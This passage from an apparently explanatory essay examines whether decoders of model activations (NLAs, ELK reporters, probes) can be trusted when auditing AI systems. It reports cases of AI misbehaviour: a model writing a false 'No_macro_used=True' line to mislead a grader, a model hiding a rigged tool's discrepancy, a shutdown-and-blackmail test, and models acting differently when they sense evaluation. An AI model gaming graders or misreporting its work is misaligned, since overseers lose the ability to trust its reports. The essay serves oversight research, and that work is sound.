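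*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects this condition, arguing that misrepresentation alone explains nothing. It also objects that Harding's account makes what a state represents depend on the task. That is a reasonable objection to a general theory, but it matters less for auditors, who usually have a particular task in mind.

None of this settles whether the activation is a belief or an instruction. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for a state that marks sentences as true or false:

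- **Accuracy:** the marks are mostly right where the model should know the answer.
- **Coherence:** a sentence and its negation get opposite marks, and paraphrases get the same one.
- **Uniformity:** one method of reading the marks works for every subject.
- **Use:** the model relies on the marks in deciding what to write.

If Claude's activation contains a belief about the reward, the same mark should appear for "You get 0.2 for an even number", and the opposite mark for "Even numbers earn nothing". We would not expect this pattern from a state that only pushed Claude towards even numbers, so the reading "Give an even number" should fail.

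The reading "the prompt says so" is harder to exclude, because a mark for "stated in the prompt" would look like a mark for "true" whenever prompts contain only true statements. Herrmann and Levinstein raise the same problem with "true and easily verifiable online" and "true and believed by most Westerners". In earlier work, they tested probes that seemed to detect truth with more than 80 percent accuracy. When they added sentences with "not", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent, even after they had trained the probes on some negated sentences.

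A network may also contain nothing that meets these standards. Herrmann and Levinstein cite evidence that the direction for truth can differ even between closely related kinds of statement, which counts against uniformity. They think it would be much less helpful in that case to say that the network has beliefs.

### If several readings are equally correct

The weights don't determine which of these theories of content is right, so someone could conclude that several translations are equally correct. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. On this view, a translation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network, and it doesn't need to be the only one.

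That is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the reward influenced Claude's answer. It may not be enough for an auditor who has to answer yes or no to a question such as "Was the network trying to please a grader?" If every acceptable translation mentions the grader, the answer is yes, and if none does, it is no. If only some do, on this view there is no answer, but the auditor still has to decide whether to approve the model.

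Counting translations would not help choose between them. If eight out of ten mention a grader, it isn't necessarily 80 percent likely that the network was representing one, because anyone can change the count by splitting one translation into many slightly different versions. In the small XOR networks, the number of explanations also depended heavily on the number of neurons.

A developer who wanted to release a model could also abuse the freedom to choose a map by looking for one under which the grader never appears. If any map is allowed, the theorem suggests that such a map will often exist. Auditors can guard against this by fixing the permitted maps and the test prompts before anyone sees the results. But if they permit only linear maps and the network represents the grader in some other form, they will wrongly conclude that the network does not represent it.

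## Claims that nothing outside the network can check

During the training of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, the instructions for one task prohibited macros, a kind of programming shortcut. Claude used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report NLA texts from this run that described the line as a trick to mislead a grader. The script shows that the line is false, but nothing in the script or the prompt shows why Claude wrote it.

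Even if the decoder were right about every claim people can check, that would be weaker evidence than it seems for a claim like this, which nothing outside the network can confirm. Researchers described the reason several years before NLAs existed.

### Two reporters with the same record

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. People watch the forecasts and approve the actions that seem to keep the diamond safe. But a forecast might show a safe diamond only because someone will have replaced it with a fake or tampered with the camera. To forecast that video accurately, the predictor has to take the replacement or tampering into account, so in some sense it contains information about what happened.

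Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can train it only on cases where they are confident of the answer. The training is meant to produce a "direct translator", which puts what the predictor has computed into human terms, but it might instead produce a "human simulator", which gives the answer a person would infer from the video and the actions.

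| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | In the room | In the room | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Gone | Gone | Yes |
| A thief leaves a convincing fake | Gone | In the room | No |

The argument runs as follows:

1. People can label only the cases in which they can tell what happened.
2. In all of those cases, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers.
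3. Training that rewards only agreement with the labels can't distinguish reporters that give the same answers.
4. In some of the other cases, the two give different answers.
5. Therefore, a perfect score on labelled cases does not show that a reporter says what the predictor knows.

The argument does not establish whether training would produce a direct translator or a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that translating would be the more natural solution, but they wanted a guarantee. Labelling errors favour the simulator. If people mislabel 10 cases out of 1,000, a perfect human simulator repeats their mistakes and matches every label, while a perfect direct translator matches only 990.

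Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of "knows", but they list signs that a predictor knows the diamond is missing. It should be able to use the relevant words as people do, and some feature of its computation should track the missing diamond and make its forecasts more accurate. They limit the problem to plain facts about the world and exclude what an AI is trying to do. An auditor who asks whether Claude meant to mislead a grader therefore faces a harder question, because there may be no fact about Claude's intention as definite as a diamond's location.

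### Attempts to favour the honest reporter

Christiano and colleagues first tried to undermine premise 2 with better labels. A person could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the result. This would catch a reporter that imitates the watchers, but not one that reaches the best conclusions any human could draw from the same video. AI assistants could teach people more, but training might still give the predictor knowledge that people would need far more computation to reach through science.

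People could also adopt whatever model of the world predicts the videos best. But that model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", and then they couldn't use it to label where the diamond is. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch. They suspect that the right correspondence between the model and ordinary things would be obvious to someone who studied the model long enough, an assumption Quine questioned in the case of translation.

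They then considered training penalties that might favour the direct translator even if both reporters matched every label.

| Penalize a reporter that… | Why this might favour the direct translator | How the human simulator could still win |
|---|---|---|
| is complex | It doesn't need a model of all human reasoning | With a large enough predictor, translation is more complex than human reasoning |
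| computes a lot | It can reuse what the predictor has worked out | Human reasoning about the training cases may be cheap to simulate |
| uses late stages of the predictor's computation | The predictor works out the theft before the final video | It may be clear that nobody will notice a theft before it is clear that there will be one |
| works with many predictors | A translation depends on the details of one predictor | It can check for the expected predictor and talk nonsense if it finds another |
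| gives answers that don't fit together | Honest answers should be consistent | It can aim to pass every consistency check that people can apply |

These counterexamples show how each penalty could fail, not that it usually would. Christiano and colleagues rejected any method if they could conceive of a single case where it failed, because they wanted one that would still work for AI far more capable than people. Christiano estimated perhaps a 50 percent chance that such a method exists and a 25 percent chance of major progress within a year.

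There still seems to be no general solution. LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes the problem as open, and EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* says that nobody has a surefire way to find out what a trained model believes. GreaterWrong's *Eliciting latent knowledge* lists a post from May 2025 about obstacles in the research agenda of Christiano's organization, the Alignment Research Center. In October 2026, Denamganaï wrote that his tests of NLAs avoid the problem rather than solve it.

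Experiments on lie detection have a similar problem. Denamganaï recounts that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes that separated deceptive from honest answers by Llama-3.3-70B almost perfectly, but a reader could have seen the deception in the transcripts. Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues then compared detectors on seven kinds of lie, and every detector did worst where the transcript alone could not reveal the lie. Alan Cooney, David Africa and Geoffrey Irving found that many models trained to lie for such tests cannot be shown to believe the opposite of what they say, so some of the labels marking answers as lies or honest may be wrong.

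### Does Claude believe it is being tested?

A verbalizer could behave much like a human simulator, recovering the situation from the activation and describing what a sensible reader would think about it, regardless of what the network was doing. The warm start encourages this because its example texts are guesses of that kind.

The problem is especially clear for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer will shut it down and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and it never mentioned a test in its written reasoning. But an NLA text contained the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

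Nobody can observe whether Claude believed this, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made three kinds of change that should strengthen or weaken such a belief and checked whether the NLA texts changed accordingly. For each transcript, they translated activations from 50 random tokens in Claude's responses and had a language model grade the texts. They flagged a transcript if even one text indicated awareness. Two of the researchers graded 186 texts by hand and agreed with the model on 97 percent of them.

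| What they changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Compared 16 evaluations with real conversations | More than 5% of transcripts flagged in 10 evaluations, including 7 in which Claude never wrote about being tested |
| Steered Claude towards or away from the idea of being tested, in 6 evaluations | Flags rose with steering towards it and fell with steering away, in all 6 |
| Rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic | Flags fell or stayed the same in all 11, though several differences were within the noise |

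Among the real conversations, 2 of 50 transcripts (4 percent) from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, were flagged. Both were about designing evaluations. The researchers took this as the approximate rate of false alarms, but a sample this small is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5 to 14 percent.

The percentages also depend heavily on the rule that one text out of 50 is enough to flag a transcript. If errors were independent, wrongly flagging about one text in 1,200 would flag 4 percent of transcripts, and one in 100 would flag about 40 percent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule arbitrary and recommend using the measure only to compare conditions. The measure can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which Claude itself mentioned a test, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens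 long. But the NLA texts did not show awareness even right next to the words in which Claude mentioned a test.

Šekrst and Geld object that these comparisons don't establish a belief, because test prompts also tend to be more artificial than real ones or to have the format of a benchmark. A state that represented only the artificiality would, like a belief, be stronger in evaluations and weaker after the prompts were rewritten to be more realistic.

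The grading gives this objection some support, because it counted "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness, although a model could recognize the format without believing that it is being evaluated. The two flagged coding conversations suggest that the NLA texts may also mention evaluations when evaluations are the topic.

Artificial prompts are a weaker explanation for the steering results, because the prompts stayed the same. But the researchers built the steering vector by comparing a prompt that said Claude was being tested with one that didn't, so the vector might represent the topic of testing. They also added it at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the verbalizer may have just described the vector they added. In three of the evaluations from Anthropic's earlier audit, steering away from the idea also made Claude write less often about being tested. The vector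 therefore affects what Claude writes, but a vector for the topic could do that too.

To separate the three readings, researchers would need to give Claude evidence about testing that is unrelated to a prompt's style or subject. For example, they could train a copy of Claude on documents stating that account numbers ending in 7 occur only in tests, and those ending in 4 only in real use. The table shows when NLA texts should mention an evaluation, depending on what the state represents.

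| Conversation | Belief that this is a test | Artificial prompt | Topic of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request, account ending in 7 | Yes | No | No |
| Benchmark-style question, account ending in 4 | No | Yes | No |
| Request for help with designing a test, account ending in 4 | No | No | Yes |

The verbalizer should come from a copy without this training, so that it can't infer from the account number that the conversation is a test. That seems feasible, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs transferred well between versions of a model, although they didn't study the transfer carefully. Researchers would also have to confirm that Claude uses the rule, for instance by checking whether the account number changes its behaviour where it is known to treat tests differently. Nobody appears to have run this experiment.

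A simpler experiment shows that an NLA can report something that is not in the text. *Models are blind outside the J-space, NLAs aren't* describes a test in which a model read the same neutral text with and without a vector for an unrelated concept added to its activations. When the concept was only a minor part of the activation, the NLA named it 46 percent of the time. It never named the concept when the vector was absent, which rules out guessing from the text. The test does not show that the NLA can tell a belief from a topic, because the added vector represented a concept, not a belief.

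Denamganaï proposes a similar experiment with character traits. Researchers would steer a model towards different personas while it processes the same transcript, so that someone who reads only the transcript could identify the persona no better than chance. They would then let the model continue and check from its answers whether the steering had produced the intended persona.

Asking Claude "Is this conversation from an evaluation?" would be much simpler than using an NLA. Anthropic's researchers prefer NLAs because the question might prompt Claude to connect clues it had not connected before, and because a deceptive model could lie. They suggest that a verbalizer has less opportunity to draw new conclusions because it sees only one activation. This is plausible, but a single activation can still contain enough information about the situation for a verbalizer to recognize a typical safety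 test.

### A prediction that someone could look up

Anthropic had better evidence when early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in other languages, as in the conversation that mentioned vodka. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied five such transcripts, which ended in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and counted how often the NLA texts for each one named a language. Mentions of the language that Claude later used appeared well before Claude wrote any of it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero.

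The NLA texts described a user whose first language was not English, often before the prompt contained any plausible sign of this. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples were mismatched, and they later found examples that paired an English prompt with a response in another language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to look for slight signs of the user's "real" language.

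Finding a real error in the training data by following a translation is stronger evidence for that translation than another fluent text about the user's background, because the verbalizer has no influence over the training data. A verbalizer that writes plausible texts will sound convincing whether or not it is right, but a wrong translation would be much less likely to lead researchers to a real error.

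The strength of the evidence depends on how likely researchers would have been to find mismatched training data if the translation were wrong. Suppose they would find it half the time if the translation were right, and 5 percent of the time if it were wrong. Finding it would then multiply the odds that the translation is right by 10. But a Russian answer to an English question is a reason to suspect mismatched training data even without an NLA. If that raised the 5 percent to 25 percent, the discovery would only double the odds.

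The early mentions of each language are useful additional evidence, because they appeared before Claude switched to it. But the researchers chose transcripts in which they knew Claude had switched languages. A stricter test would use NLA texts from the prompts alone to predict in which conversations Claude would switch, and to which language.

Confirming one claim in a translation doesn't confirm the rest. In another of Anthropic's cases, Claude had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA texts suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and went back to that answer afterwards. The researchers checked this with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output. A feature for numbers ending in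 91 did outweigh one for numbers ending in 92.

The NLA texts also mentioned deception at the token where Claude gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that Claude had noticed the discrepancy. If Claude had planned to deceive, the texts might have mentioned deception at earlier tokens, but they did not. Their interpretation is reasonable, but the graph supports only the account of where the number came from.

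### Whether false details should lower trust in the rest

Most claims have no attribution graph or training example to confirm them. Often the only guide is then the decoder's accuracy on claims that can be checked, and that accuracy is frequently poor. Denamganaï quotes *WorkspaceBench*, a 2026 LessWrong post by Camila Blank, Agam Bhatia, Euan Ong and Neel Nanda. It concludes that, if a decoder's verifiable claims are largely false, "we put low confidence on the trustworthiness of the unverifiable claims". Ong is also a lead author on Anthropic's NLA paper.

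Denamganaï reports that Blank and colleagues tested whether decoders could find intermediate results in Qwen3.6-27B. For example, when the model completes "The chemical symbol for the element with atomic number 26 is" with "Fe", the decoder should find "iron". The researchers kept only questions that the model usually answered correctly without written reasoning and whose prompt and continuation did not name the intermediate result. NLAs found many of the intermediate results, but nearly every NLA text also contained a claim that the surrounding text contradicted.

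Nearly every text can contain a false claim even when most claims are true. For example, if each text makes ten independent claims and each claim has an 80 percent chance of being true, 89 percent of texts will contain at least one false claim. However, the studies that counted individual claims in NLAs for open models found that most were false or unsupported, so Blank and colleagues have good reason to be cautious.

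Their inference assumes that a decoder is about as reliable on claims nobody can check as on claims people can check. Šekrst and Geld go further and propose treating the error rate on checkable claims as a lower bound on the error rate for claims about what the network is doing. There is reason to expect more errors in those claims, because they start as guesses in the warm-start texts, and *How robust are natural language autoencoders* showed that joint training does little to correct a bad start.

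But the error rate could also be lower. Many false claims about the input concern names and quotations, which the activation may no longer contain, and it may hold a clearer record of the current computation than of the earlier text. The results of Blank and colleagues fit this, because NLAs found intermediate results such as "iron" despite their errors. However, the researchers chose many of the tasks because the intermediate result could be inferred from the prompt, and a verbalizer might have inferred it the same way.

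So the error rate on checkable claims is a sensible starting point for estimating the error rate on uncheckable ones, though the latter could be lower. The estimate is most informative when the two kinds of claim are equally specific. For example, frequent errors in quotations should lower trust in a quoted line of reasoning more than in the general claim that the network is considering a grader.

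Many errors on checkable claims are a good reason to distrust the translations, but accuracy on those claims would be weaker evidence for trusting them. A human simulator gets every checkable case right and still fails when people can't see what happened, so having few errors isn't enough to justify trust in claims about what the network intends.

Even a decoder that never makes a false claim can fail by leaving out the one fact that matters. In Denamganaï's experiment with hints, the main problem was that the texts left out the hint.

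### Training a network to be readable

Instead of trying to make the decoder more honest, developers could train the target network to store certain information where a simple probe can find it. Dingeto developed a method of this kind, called RECAP, in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*. During training, small linear predictors read the network's activations and try to recover content that the developers have chosen, such as whether certain words occurred in the recent text. The network learns to reduce

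L = L(language) + *w* · L(predictors)

where L(language) is its ordinary error in predicting text, L(predictors) is the error of the small predictors, and *w* sets how much they count. The network therefore has a reason to keep the chosen content readable. Afterwards, researchers fit a new probe that played no part in the training, so a private convention between the network and the original predictors can't produce a good score.

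Dingeto continued training Pythia-160M with 64 chosen words, which did not measurably worsen its text predictions. He then trained an NLA and used a new probe to check the NLA's claims about these words. The chance that the probe rated a true claim above a false one was 0.96 with RECAP and 0.82 without it.

The probe also worked when Dingeto deliberately falsified the texts, replacing true words with whichever false ones lowered the reconstruction score least. The probe for the RECAP network still scored 0.95, while the one for the ordinary network fell to 0.51, no better than guessing.

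The NLA itself remained unreliable. Of the words it stated, 44 percent had occurred in the text, compared with 6 percent for the ordinary network. An auditor would therefore do better to use the probe than the translation.

RECAP did not help with words that Dingeto had not chosen in advance, for which the probe scored 0.66 with RECAP and 0.70 without it. Developers also have to continue the training, because the content became harder to read within a few hundred steps after the predictors were removed. With 512 words, a badly designed version reduced its training error by nearly always predicting that a word was absent, and only the independent probe showed that it had made nothing readable.

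RECAP shows what the network stores but not whether the network uses it. When Dingeto altered the activations that held the chosen content, the network's behaviour hardly changed. A network could contain an accurate record that the probe can read, yet use other information when it acts.

The method also needs correct labels during training. A program can easily supply them for words by checking whether each one occurred. To make "I am trying to mislead the grader" readable in the same way, developers would need examples in which they already knew whether the network was trying to do so. If people labeled those examples by judging transcripts, the network might learn to store what a person would conclude from the transcript, which is the human simulator's answer.
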